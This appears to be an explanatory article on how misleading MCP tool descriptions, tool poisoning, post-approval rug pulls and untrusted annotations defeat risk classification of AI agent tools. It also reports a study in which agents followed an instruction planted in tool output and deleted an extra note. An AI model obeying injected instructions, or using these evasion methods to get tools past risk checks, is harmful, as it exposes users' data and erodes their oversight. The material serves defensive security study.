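# Deceptive and understated tool descriptions, and how they defeat risk classification of AI agent tools

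## How agent tools describe themselves and how a risk class is read from the description

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act outside the conversation, such as by searching a disk, sending an email, changing a database or paying a bill. The model acts by calling tools, which are functions that each have a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, a formal list of the arguments the function accepts. Whoever writes the tool also writes its description. Some systems that supervise agents use that description to judge how much harm the tool could do. If the tool looks harmless, they let it run without asking anyone. An author who omits or misstates an effect can therefore get a harmful tool rated harmless.

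### Servers, hosts and the tool list

The dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or a remote one. A host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or chat program. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the servers. The host contains a small component for each server, called a client, which exchanges messages with that server. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) observe in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that people often say "client" when they mean the whole application.

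One tool will serve as the example throughout. Its description is "Search local files by name". Its code does search local files by name, and it also uploads the user's query to a remote server. The example comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who measured mismatches of this kind in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), fixes the messages that pass between host and server before and during a call:

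1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server answers with one entry per tool. An entry has a name and an input schema, normally a description, and sometimes annotations, which are optional fields where the author declares a property such as "this tool only reads" (and which clients must not trust unless they trust the server). The entry for the file-search tool could look like this:

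```json
{
  "name": "search_files",
  "description": "Search local files by name.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["name"]
  }
}
```

3. The host gives these entries to the model together with the user's request. Suppose the user is looking for a letter from a clinic. The model compares the descriptions with the request, picks `search_files` and fills in the argument.
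4. The host can stop here and ask the user. If it does not, or if the user agrees, it sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument.
5. The server runs the code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

The upload happens in the last step, inside the server. The server returns a list of matching files, as the description suggests, but the query (perhaps the name of an illness) has left the machine. The model never sees the code, and Shi and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in mechanism for checking a description against the implementation.

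### Why hosts sort tools into risk classes

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show confirmation prompts. It does not require any particular design, and many applications have no prompt. Majeed and colleagues found a blocking approval step in only 37.2% of the 1,723 MCP applications they collected from GitHub. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the default settings of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent development kits. They found that 7 prompt before ordinary MCP calls and 32 have no approval step unless somebody configures one.

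Running tools without approval is risky because a model can follow instructions planted in a tool's output. Yao and colleagues had agents list a user's notes and delete one of them, and planted an instruction in the returned list to delete a second. Four of the five low-cost models they tested carried out the extra deletion in 479 of 960 runs. But *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a framework for personal agents, argues that requiring explicit approval for every call would make an agent unusable in practice. Yao and colleagues measured part of this burden by pairing 25 applications with tools that a rule-based filter had flagged as possibly destructive but that were not. By default, the user faces a prompt in 32.5% of those pairs. If every application prompted unless the tool's author had annotated it as safe, the user would face one in 82.6%.

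A risk class is a level that a person or program assigns to a tool according to the harm its use could do. The host sets a rule for each level, such as letting a tool read data without approval but requiring a person to approve deletions and payments. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool low, medium or high by whether it reads or writes, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money it can move. The rating then triggers automatic responses, such as pausing for further checks.

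A tool's risk class need not depend on its description. *SemaClaw* classifies tools by origin. Tools that ship with the runtime run freely, and every tool from a user-installed MCP server needs consent on each call. That rule would require consent for the file-search tool, but also for every legitimate file search. Hosts that want fewer prompts need to know what a tool does, and they mostly rely on text to find out.

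*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that audits an agent's tool calls against a plan but is meant to spare harmless lookups. Its designers read the descriptions of the 69 tools in a standard test environment, once and by hand, and sorted them into 44 local reads, one external read and 24 writes or outward actions. Local reads skip the audit's four checks, on the reasoning that a read provoked by an attacker does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, and those later steps are still audited. This reasoning holds as long as a local read does nothing but read. The file-search tool would be classed as a local read, but it sends data out during the read itself, leaving no later step to audit. The single external read fetches web pages, and the designers kept it under audit because a web address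 can carry data out. A careful reader can find that channel because the tool's stated purpose is to fetch pages, but could not find the file-search tool's upload from its description, however carefully they read it.

Other schemes use less text or add other evidence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), an interpretability study, assigns tiers by groups of keywords, with search, retrieval and lookup all counted as low. It put 920 distinct tools in the low tier, 27 in the medium and 21 in the high. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) rates each call instead of each tool, using four tiers based on reversibility and reach, so a narrow read and a bulk export through the same tool can get different ratings. This fixes a weakness of per-tool labels, but the evidence it adds is the call's arguments, and the arguments to `search_files` are the same whether or not the tool also does the upload.

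Descriptions are convenient for classifying risk because they arrive with the tool list, before anything has run, and in one format whatever programming language the author used. A model can sort thousands of them in a batch. Code is harder to obtain and process. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, gathered 124,267 server projects from 17 marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from their source code. This required identifying 56 patterns for registering a tool across seven programming languages, and about 11% of the projects still fell outside those languages. Extraction only locates the tools and the functions behind them, and judging what the functions do is a further step. With a remote server, the host may have no code to inspect.

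### A tool as a pair

Shi and colleagues write a tool as a pair $T = (D, C)$. $D$ is everything the model can see before the call, that is the name, the schema and the descriptive text, and $C$ is the code. Two things follow from each half. From $D$ a reader infers a claimed function $\Phi_{\text{claim}}$ and a set of disclosed effects on the environment $\Psi_{\text{claim}}$; running $C$ yields an actual function $\Phi_{\text{act}}$ and actual effects $\Psi_{\text{act}}$. The description and the code are inconsistent when

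$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}).$$

An undeclared side effect is any member of $\Psi_{\text{act}}$ that is missing from $\Psi_{\text{claim}}$, meaning an effect of running $C$ that is not described in $D$. The upload is one example. The condition on effects requires only that actual effects be declared, so an author who warns of an effect that never occurs does not breach it. This makes sense for safety, since an excess warning causes at most a needless prompt.

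Let $r(D)$ be the risk class a reader assigns from the description alone, and $r(C)$ the class the code warrants, both on the same ordered scale. A tool is under-labelled when $r(D) < r(C)$. On the three-tier scale in *Beyond the Black Box*, the file-search tool has $r(D)$ = low because it is described as a search, and $r(C)$ = high because its code communicates outbound, which that scale puts in the top tier.

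A tool can have an undeclared side effect without being under-labelled, or be under-labelled without having one. A file-deletion tool that also sends an undisclosed usage report is already in the top risk class, so the host will still ask for approval, but the user will approve the deletion without knowing about the report. A hasty reader can also under-label a tool whose description is honest, as would have happened with the web-page tool above if its sorters had considered only the word "read".

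The code does not fully determine $r(C)$ either. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on what other tools the agent has in the same session. To compare $D$ with $C$, it is enough to hold the setting constant and ask whether a reader of the description would choose a lower class than a reader of the code.

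### Five ways a description can mislead

The running example, "Search local files by name", is a case of omission. Every word of it is true, so nothing in the text looks wrong. Shi and colleagues describe seven types of inconsistency, which cover omission, falsehood and vagueness in finer detail. They also give a milder case of omission, in which a weather tool saves the queried city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Its developer may well regard this as ordinary personalisation.

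A false description is a cruder deception than an omission. The description "Search local files by name" could belong to a tool that deletes the named file. A reader of $D$ would get the risk class just as wrong, but users usually notice a falsehood about the main function the first time they use the tool, because they get no search results and the file is gone. An omitted upload is harder to notice because the tool still does its visible job.

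Descriptions can also be too vague to support any class. "Process local files" fits searching, renaming, compressing and deleting equally well, so the classifier has to guess. A cautious classifier picks the highest class the words allow, while one that looks for alarming words finds none. Some tools have no description at all. Shi and colleagues found 2,170 of these among the 19,200 tools in their collection. They tentatively attribute the gaps to the Python development kit, which can take the description from the comment at the head of the function and leaves it blank if the developer wrote no comment.

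In tool poisoning, a tool's author puts instructions to the model inside the description, aiming to steer whoever reads it rather than to misreport the code. Shi and colleagues distinguish poisoning from inconsistency because a poisoned description can still match its implementation. If the risk classifier is itself a language model, it reads the instructions too.

The last way, change after approval, needs no misleading words at the time of reading. In this method, often called a rug pull, the author replaces $(D, C)$ after the user has accepted it, so a risk class that was right when assigned may no longer be right. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server's tool list change over time. A server that has declared the capability should then notify subscribed clients, and the client fetches the new list, but the specified message flow has no step in which the host asks the user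 again. If the author changes only $C$, the list stays the same and the server has nothing to announce.

### Careless and deceptive authors

A tool's description can be misleading without any bad intent. Shi and colleagues define inconsistency without reference to the developer's motives, and the ordinary causes they list are code that changes without the description being updated, and defaults and preconditions that nobody wrote down. If a tool leaks a user's query, the harm is the same whether the developer hid the leak or forgot to mention it, and the risk class is too low in both cases.

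Which remedies are likely to work depends on whether the author was careless or meant to deceive. Better documentation habits or a reminder at publication could fix many of the careless cases, and nobody has written that code to defeat an automated comparison with its description. An author who means to deceive can word the description with the classifier in mind, keep the main function working, and wait until after approval to change anything. The rate of inconsistency measured across ordinary servers therefore shows how often descriptions fail to match the code, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a check would catch deliberate deception.

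### The shift towards tools that act

Under-labelling matters more as agents do more than look things up. The main evidence for that shift is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford of 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. It sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of tool usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

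"Usage" here means package downloads from two software registries, which Stein could match to 3,854 of the servers. Each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server, whether or not an agent ever called it. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Among published tools, as opposed to downloaded ones, only 36% are action tools and about half are for perception. The rise is therefore a change in what people install, driven mostly by general-purpose tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to classify even when their descriptions are honest, because the same browser tool can download a needed file or malware.

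Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the categories, and human validators agreed with it on 81% of the tools they checked. The model worked from published READMEs and tool listings, so it would have classified the file-search tool as perception. If understated descriptions are common in the sample, the true share of tools that act is higher than Stein reports.

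## Risk labels assigned to 6,108 tools from name and description alone

When an agent has thousands of tools available, a retrieval program compares the user's request with the tools' descriptions and passes the model a short list. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, wanted that program to prefer harmless tools, so they first assigned a risk class to each of 6,108 tools from two public collections, UltraTool (2,032) and Seal-Tools (4,076). The raters saw only each tool's name and description.

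### Five levels and three annotators

The rubric has five levels:

- L1, safe: the tool only reads, with no side effects and no sensitive access.
- L2, low: minor reversible actions, or access to personal data that is not sensitive.
- L3, medium: access to sensitive data, or writes that persist.
- L4, high: actions that nobody can undo, or power over security controls or the system as a whole.
- L5, critical: harm on a large scale, a break-in to a system, or a grave loss of privacy.

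Three language-model annotators (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) received the same short prompt, which contained the tool's name and description and instructions to consider scope of impact, reversibility and data sensitivity and return a single integer. If all three votes agree, the label stands. If the highest and lowest votes differ by 1, the label is the median, so votes of 2, 3 and 3 give L3. If they differ by 2 or more, as with votes of 1, 1 and 3, the researchers review the tool themselves.

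| Collection | Krippendorff's alpha | Span 0 | Span 1 | Span 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraTool | 0.523 | 928 (45.7%) | 767 (37.7%) | 337 (16.6%) |
| Seal-Tools | 0.856 | 3,440 (84.4%) | 196 (4.8%) | 440 (10.8%) |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Li and colleagues attribute UltraTool's lower alpha to its tool descriptions, which are more varied and abstract than the more standard ones in Seal-Tools. Altogether, 777 tools, about one in eight, went to human review.

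As a further check, a researcher who had not seen the released labels rated 150 tools drawn at random from both collections. The researcher's level matched the released one exactly for 60.0% of the tools and was within one level for 77.3%. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts a miss by two levels four times as heavily as a miss by one, was only 0.362. One reason is that about 94% of the released labels are L1 or L2, so much of the agreement would be expected by chance. A random sample of 150 would also contain only eight or nine tools at L3 or above, too few to show how reliably the method identifies dangerous tools.

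When the researcher's label and the released label differed by two or more levels, it was mostly because the tool's description was vague about access to personal, financial or health data. In these cases, the researcher chose the more cautious level, while the released labels tended to reflect a harmless reading of the same text.

An annotator using this rubric would rate "Search local files by name" L1, or perhaps L2 if the annotator counts file names as personal data. But the tool's code uploads the search query, which may name an illness, so the tool belongs at L3 or above. Three annotators reading the same true but incomplete description would probably agree to within one level, so the span rule would not send this tool to a person.

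### A risk score computed from the text

In its basic form the retrieval system does not look these labels up. It uses them to train a small network, the risk head, that predicts risk from a tool's text. An existing encoder turns the text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the risk head maps that vector to a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards $(r-1)/4$ for a tool with label $r$, so L1 corresponds to 0 and L5 to 1. A second head scores how well the tool fits the request, and the system ranks tools by

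$$s(q,t) = f_{\text{rel}}(q,t) - \lambda f_{\text{risk}}(t),$$

where $q$ is the request, $t$ is the tool and $\lambda$ (0.1 in the main experiments) sets how much risk counts. The risk head receives neither the request nor the arguments of any call, and it never receives code. It also reduced exposure to risky tools on a test set of tools absent from its training data, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned from descriptions and had not memorised individual tools. With honest authors that is the desired behaviour. But it also means that a tool nobody has reviewed gets its score from the company its words keep.

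On UltraTool, 17.6% of the tools in the original retriever's top five were L3 or above. Training for relevance alone raised that to 18.8%, the risk head lowered it to 13.8%, and an optional filter that allows at most one such tool in the list brought it down to 7.3%. But among requests that needed a riskier tool, the share with a suitable one in the top five dropped from 66.0% to 39.7%.

The ranking formula also favours mild wording, so an understated description both lowers a tool's apparent risk and improves its chance of reaching the model. A tool whose text scores like a typical L4 loses about 0.075 points, while one that scores like an L1 loses almost nothing. For comparison, the training target is a gap of 0.1 between the relevance scores of right and wrong tools.

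Li and colleagues also ran a stress test with 30 requests for which a safe or appropriate tool existed but the retriever tended to return similar-sounding risky ones. The filtered system cut the share of L3-or-above tools in the top five from 39.3% to 11.1%, but it ranked relevant tools less well. The risky tools in this test have descriptions that sound risky, and no experiment in the study includes a description that misstates or omits what a tool does. The study's exposure measures could not have detected such a description, because they count risky tools using labels assigned from names and descriptions alone. If an annotator had rated a harmful tool L1, each recommendation of it would have counted as a success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a score computed from descriptions misses hazards that arise in execution, and they present it as a supplement to permission controls and user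 confirmation.

### Keyword tiers, and what happened when evaluators saw the code

*Beyond the Black Box* presents its keyword tiers as heuristic, and its published examples show how much a tool's tier depends on its name. The tool `run-code` is in the medium tier, with tools that generate images and create folders, while `python_exec` and `execute_bash_code` are in the high tier, though all three names suggest running code. The paper uses the tiers as labels to train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a tier from a model's internal activations just before it calls a tool. At best, these probes reproduce the keyword scheme, including its mistakes. For the model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe matched the keyword tier on 90.3% of held-out tool calls, helped by the large number of low-tier calls. On a second benchmark, without retraining, the match fell to 46.6%.

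Simple rules miss many destructive tools even when nobody is trying to deceive. Yao and colleagues assumed honest servers and flagged possibly destructive tools by verb, annotation, confirmation code or description. When they then listed every tool in 40 repositories, they found that the rules had missed 83% of the destructive ones.

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough reading of tool metadata, for cases where an analyst has nothing else. This applies to 3,007 of the 18,770 servers (16.0%) in the official MCP registry, which offer a remote endpoint but no package or source repository. The paper's system, MCPSEC, rates a tool's exposure to attack rather than the harm it can do. It estimates whether text that an attacker planted in a web page or message could pass through the tool to the model. The language model GPT-5.4 guesses from the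 name, description and schema how data moves inside the tool. It then labels each flow on four axes: how intact the outside content arrives, how easily an attacker can plant it, whether the output can carry free text, and how far the tool sanitises the content.

Zhang and colleagues ran MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers without giving it the code, and it flagged 143. Members of the team then rated those 143 tools on the same axes without seeing MCPSEC's labels, first from the metadata and later with the source code open.

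| Axis | Agreement from metadata | Agreement after reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Content arrives intact | 83.9% | 67.1% |
| Output can carry free text | 86.7% | 62.9% |
| Sanitisation | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Attacker can plant content | 86.7% | not reassessed |
| Mean | 83.6% (four axes) | 66.4% (three axes) |

The two means cover different axes. On the three axes that the evaluators reassessed, mean agreement fell from 82.5% to 66.4%. MCPSEC's labels were the same both times, so agreement dropped because the evaluators changed their minds once they saw what the tools did. Human and machine had agreed partly because they made the same guesses from the same text. High agreement between readers of a description, the only kind Li and colleagues could measure, is therefore weak evidence that the description is right.

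The code was often less dangerous than the text had suggested. Of MCPSEC's 143 attack scenarios, evaluators judged 35 implausible after reading the code, in most cases because the tool returned only an identifier, a count or a reworked summary. MCPSEC is designed to over-flag rather than miss risks, and it flagged 81% of the tools it was given, which helps explain why it caught 94 of the 95 tools in which the team confirmed a vulnerability. Its results depend on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that the metadata is truthful, if incomplete, and they leave malicious servers out of scope.

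### Most descriptions do not mention risk

A missing warning is only a weak clue that a tool description is hiding something, because few descriptions contain warnings. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected to 100 servers, chosen largely by popularity, and collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools. Only 130 of them (7.00%) gave any security guidance, such as a restriction on use or access. Another 27.75% stated operating constraints, such as required input. The largest group, 65.19%, stated only the basic function, averaging about 15 tokens.

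A description can disclose that a tool uploads data without giving any security guidance about the upload. The figures still show that a description like "Search local files by name" is typical in length and content, so a reader who distrusted every description this short would distrust about two tools in three.

### Two tools with one description

A better model or a longer prompt might fix the weakness described so far, but neither would stop someone who deliberately writes a deceptive description. As in the previous section, $D$ is everything the model can see of a tool before calling it, and $C$ is the tool's code.

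1. A description-only classifier works from $D$ alone. If two tools have the same $D$, it gives them the same class. (A language model may answer differently on different runs, but its chances of giving each answer are the same for both tools.)
2. The author writes $D$, and the protocol has no mechanism that ties it to $C$.
3. Some descriptions earn a low class. If none did, the host would ask for approval on every call and would have no use for the classifier.
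4. So the author of a harmful tool can give it a description that already earns a low class, and the host will assign that class to the harmful tool.

Even an accurate classifier can miss every deceptive tool if it sees only names and descriptions. Suppose one correctly rates 1,000 honest tools, of which 57 deserve L3 or above (the proportion in Li and colleagues' labels). Ten developers then each publish a tool that uploads the user's queries but is described as "Search local files by name". The classifier rates all ten L1. Its accuracy over the 1,010 tools is 99.0%, but it misses all ten deceptive tools.

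A worse classifier might wrongly flag 4% of harmless tools. If the ten authors copy harmless descriptions at random, it will flag 0.4 of their tools on average, because it flags copied descriptions as often as the honest originals. Reducing its false alarms therefore makes it slightly worse at catching copies, and it will never catch an author who copies a description that it always passes.

Sending doubtful cases to a person does not solve this problem, because whether a case looks doubtful also depends on the text. Li and colleagues escalate when annotators disagree. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a proxy, a program between host and server, in which a language model labels each tool from its name, description and schema. If the model fails or reports low confidence, the proxy asks the user. That is a sensible default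 for a vague description, but a clear description of a harmless function gives the model no reason for low confidence, whatever the code does.

Zhang and colleagues' framing shows why reading descriptions more imaginatively also has a limit. They treat a description as defining the set of all programs that would do what it says, and look for dangers that at least one of those programs would have. If the description is false, the real program is outside the set. If the description merely omits an upload, the real program is in the set, but almost any tool's description also allows for a version that uploads something, so a reader who flagged every tool that might do so would flag almost all of them.

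### What limits the author's choice of description

A tool's author profits only if a model calls the tool, which limits Premise 4's assumption that the author can attach any description to any code and still profit. Models choose tools by their descriptions, and small changes in wording can change how often a tool is called. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of episodes on graph problems under three different descriptions. A harmful tool described as a unit converter would run only when somebody wanted units converted. The file-search tool's author is hardly affected by this limit, because the tool really does search files and so its description attracts the right calls.

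The schema constrains a tool more tightly than the description does, above all when the server is remote. A remote server receives only what the host sends it, so a tool with a single `name` field gets names, and an author who wants the contents of a medical letter must declare a field that could hold them. A careful reader can sometimes find an effect in the schema that the description omits. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by how far their effects can be reversed. It reports that an AI assistant proposed the lowest class for a tool called `browser_find` and overlooked an option for naming an output file. But the schema doesn't describe what happens to the inputs after the tool receives them. A plain text field accepts almost anything, and a server on the user's own machine may be able to read files and saved passwords that never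 pass through an argument.

Users will also notice some effects, such as a missing folder or an unexpected payment, and the developer of a tool that causes them should expect complaints and removal from the marketplace. This gives users real protection when the effect can be undone. It helps less with a deletion without a backup or a completed transfer, because a single call does the damage before the user finds out, and it doesn't help with a hidden upload.

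Because of these limits, the argument is weakest for tools whose main function is harmful and visible, and strongest for tools that perform a legitimate function but also secretly read or send data. An author willing to build a working version of a popular, useful tool can copy its description without much difficulty.

### Why an admission counts and a denial does not

Descriptions are still useful evidence when they admit a risk. An author who writes "permanently deletes the folder" accepts more approval prompts and, in a system like Li and colleagues', a lower ranking, which hardly anyone would do for a tool that deletes nothing. A claim that a tool is harmless is weaker evidence because it has no such drawback and brings the same benefit whether or not it is true.

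In an invented example that illustrates the difference, 940 of 1,000 tools are harmless, 50 are harmful but have honest authors, and 10 are harmful and have deceptive authors. A few harmless tools carry needless warnings, and a few honest authors forget to mention an effect.

| Tools | Number | Description admits harm | Description does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 940 | 9 | 931 |
| Harmful, author not deceptive | 50 | 40 | 10 |
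| Harmful, author deceptive | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 49 | 951 |

A tool has a 6% chance of being harmful before anyone reads its description. If its author discloses harm in the description, the chance rises to 82% (40 in 49). If not, it falls to about 2% (20 in 951), entirely because honest authors disclosed harm in their descriptions. The chance that a tool comes from a deceptive author rises slightly, from 1.0% among all tools to 1.05% among those with no disclosed harm.

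Suppose 300 harmless tools and all ten deceptive ones add a sentence saying that no data leaves the machine. Of the 310 tools with that sentence, 3.2% are deceptive, so the sentence is a mild reason for suspicion. To blend in, deceptive authors could add it only as often as honest ones do, which would leave the chance that a tool with the sentence is deceptive at 1%. The sentence could lower that chance only if deceptive authors were less likely than honest ones to write it.

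A simple rule follows. Let $b$ be the class that a tool gets from evidence its author does not control, such as a review of the code or the permissions of the environment it runs in. The tool's final class should be

$$r = \max\bigl(b,\; r(D)\bigr).$$

The description may raise the class above $b$ but never lower it. The same rule applies to an author-set annotation declaring that a tool only reads, because it is a machine-readable denial.

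The rule depends heavily on $b$, and when nobody has independent evidence about a tool, the host must choose a default. With a low default, the file-search tool passes as before. A low default also discourages disclosure, because an author who discloses an upload gets prompts and a silent competitor does not, so over time fewer authors would disclose. With the highest class as the default, authors gain nothing by staying silent, but the description no longer affects the class, which is already at its maximum. Hosts turned to descriptions because they wanted fewer prompts, and the rule forbids using them for that purpose.

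Waghmare and Sufi's design follows the same logic, assigning R4, the highest class, to any call its classifier does not recognise. A rule that lowers a call's class should positively identify a narrow form of call, not just check that alarming keywords are absent. Their example is a database query that begins with `SELECT`, the command for reading records, which looks read-only but can invoke functions that do more than read. To reduce prompts, the design uses a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers. Each server's record links to source evidence, and 333 of the tools have a base class of R0.

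Records of this kind take labour to produce and contain errors. Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited theirs with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. They caution that the match rate is not an estimate of accuracy. Even so, the pattern suggests that ratings based on independent evidence can also be too low, and that a candid description that raises a tool's risk class would sometimes correct them.

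### An experiment that seems to be missing

A direct test would involve taking tools whose code somebody has reviewed, rewriting each description to leave out a known effect, having the same classifier rate both versions, and counting how many tools get a lower risk rating. Searches of arXiv turn up no published study that does this.

The closest study is *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025), which offered models a benign retrieval tool alongside a variant whose description emphasized details about the user. A second language model judged whether each particular use of the tool was safe or unsafe, so the study does not show how wording affects a risk class assigned to the tool itself. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) addresses tool authors who publish misleading descriptions, and it defends against them by generating new descriptions from the code. However, it studies which tool the model selects,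 and it assumes the code does nothing overtly malicious, so there is no hidden harm that a label could fail to reflect.

The experiment would be redundant for an exact copy, since the same input gives the same output. For partial copies, it would measure how much an author has to leave out before the class drops, how often the tool's name or schema keeps the class up anyway, and whether models still call the tool after the rewrite. Without those figures, the identical-description argument shows that the deception is possible against any description-only classifier, but not how much effort it takes when the author cannot copy exactly.

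## Safety annotations that tool authors set themselves

Tool authors can also declare risk in a form that a host can use without interpreting prose. Since March 2025, MCP has let authors attach four true-or-false fields, called hints, to a tool's entry in the tool list. But MCP does not verify the hints, just as it does not verify descriptions.

### The four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol schema defines them as follows.

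| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the author omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (false means that it only adds things) | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does (false means a closed domain, such as a memory store) | true |

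The second and third hints apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false. The defaults are pessimistic, so a host that follows them treats a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data and contact outside parties.

An honest author would set `openWorldHint` to true for the tool described as "Search local files by name", which also uploads the query. The right value of `readOnlyHint` is less clear. The tool changes no files, and the definition covers modifying an environment, not sending data out of it, so an honest author could mark the tool read-only. A host that skips its prompt for read-only tools would then run the upload without asking. `destructiveHint` has a similar gap. A tool that sends email adds a message and deletes nothing, so its author could fairly mark it non-destructive.

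### The trust rule

The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The schema adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain how they arrived at this rule. During review of the original proposal, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every field a hint, make distrust the default, and let each client decide how much weight to give the hints based on what it knows about the server.

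The rule therefore leaves the client to judge the server instead of the tool. The client can't do this from the name and version the server reports, because the Model Context Protocol schema warns that the protocol does not verify them and that clients should not rely on them for security. According to the maintainers' post, most clients trust a server once the user has installed it, so installing a deceptive server is enough to make it trusted.

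It is also unsettled whether an annotation should ever remove the need for user confirmation. The specification's safety principles require hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, although the protocol cannot enforce this. Yet the maintainers' post gives skipping the confirmation dialog as its example of how a client might use `readOnlyHint`. The group now working on annotations lists their relation to trust and human approval among its open questions.

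### What authors declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their tool lists. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so their data cover only what the servers declared about them.

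Each of the four hints can be true, false or missing, which allows 81 combinations. The combination of read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world accounts for 39.9% of the tools, and another 26.0% have no annotation. These figures depend heavily on a single publisher, which supplies 1,274 of the responding servers and 45.0% of the tools, and always fills in all four hints.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
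|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four hints filled in | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| The most common combination in the full census | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Declared destructive and not read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

A filled-in hint is poor evidence that somebody considered that particular tool, because a template can put the same values on thousands of tools. Those values may still be accurate for all of them, and Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about tool authors' intentions.

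Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own machine. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 published through npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. By the same method, 41.5% of tools had none in an earlier, hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, so studies that choose servers for popularity or reliability will make annotation look more common than it is.

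Of the 194 servers in the random draw that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. This all-or-nothing pattern suggests that whether a tool is annotated depends more on the developer's habits or software than on how dangerous the tool is. A host can therefore infer little about risk from a missing annotation, although the protocol's defaults require it to assume the worst.

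Tool authors seldom label a tool as destructive. In the 40 repositories whose tools Yao and colleagues listed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive, while only 3.1% of tools in the remote census are annotated as such. The difference does not measure dishonesty, because the populations differ and Yao and colleagues use a broader definition that includes sending messages. They estimate more directly that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step in the server, and that 20% have only the annotation, though the confidence intervals are wide (43–88% and 6–44%).

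### What hosts do with the hints

The same study measured what happens when a model calls a destructive tool under default settings. Yao and colleagues took 1,000 repositories from the official registry, the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 others chosen at random, all written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Their rule-based filter found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. They excluded 100 of these that they had used to develop the filter, then drew 366 from the rest for closer reading.

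Two language models from different developers independently labelled each of the 366 tools, with access to the source code. A tool counted as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The models agreed on 89% of the tools, and a third model settled the rest, giving 269 destructive tools. Two people then checked a sample of 60 and agreed with the label for 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled a tool destructive because of an action the people judged reversible or harmless, so the labels tend to overcount destructive tools.

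For the hosts, an AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary tool call through the source code of 25 applications and 16 development kits. A second agent, from a different vendor, traced 20 of them independently and reached the same result each time. None of the kits has an approval step unless a developer adds one. The applications divide as follows:

- 16 have no approval step by default, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n.
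- Seven prompt before ordinary calls: VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI.
- Codex CLI decides from the annotations.
- Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language-model classifier.

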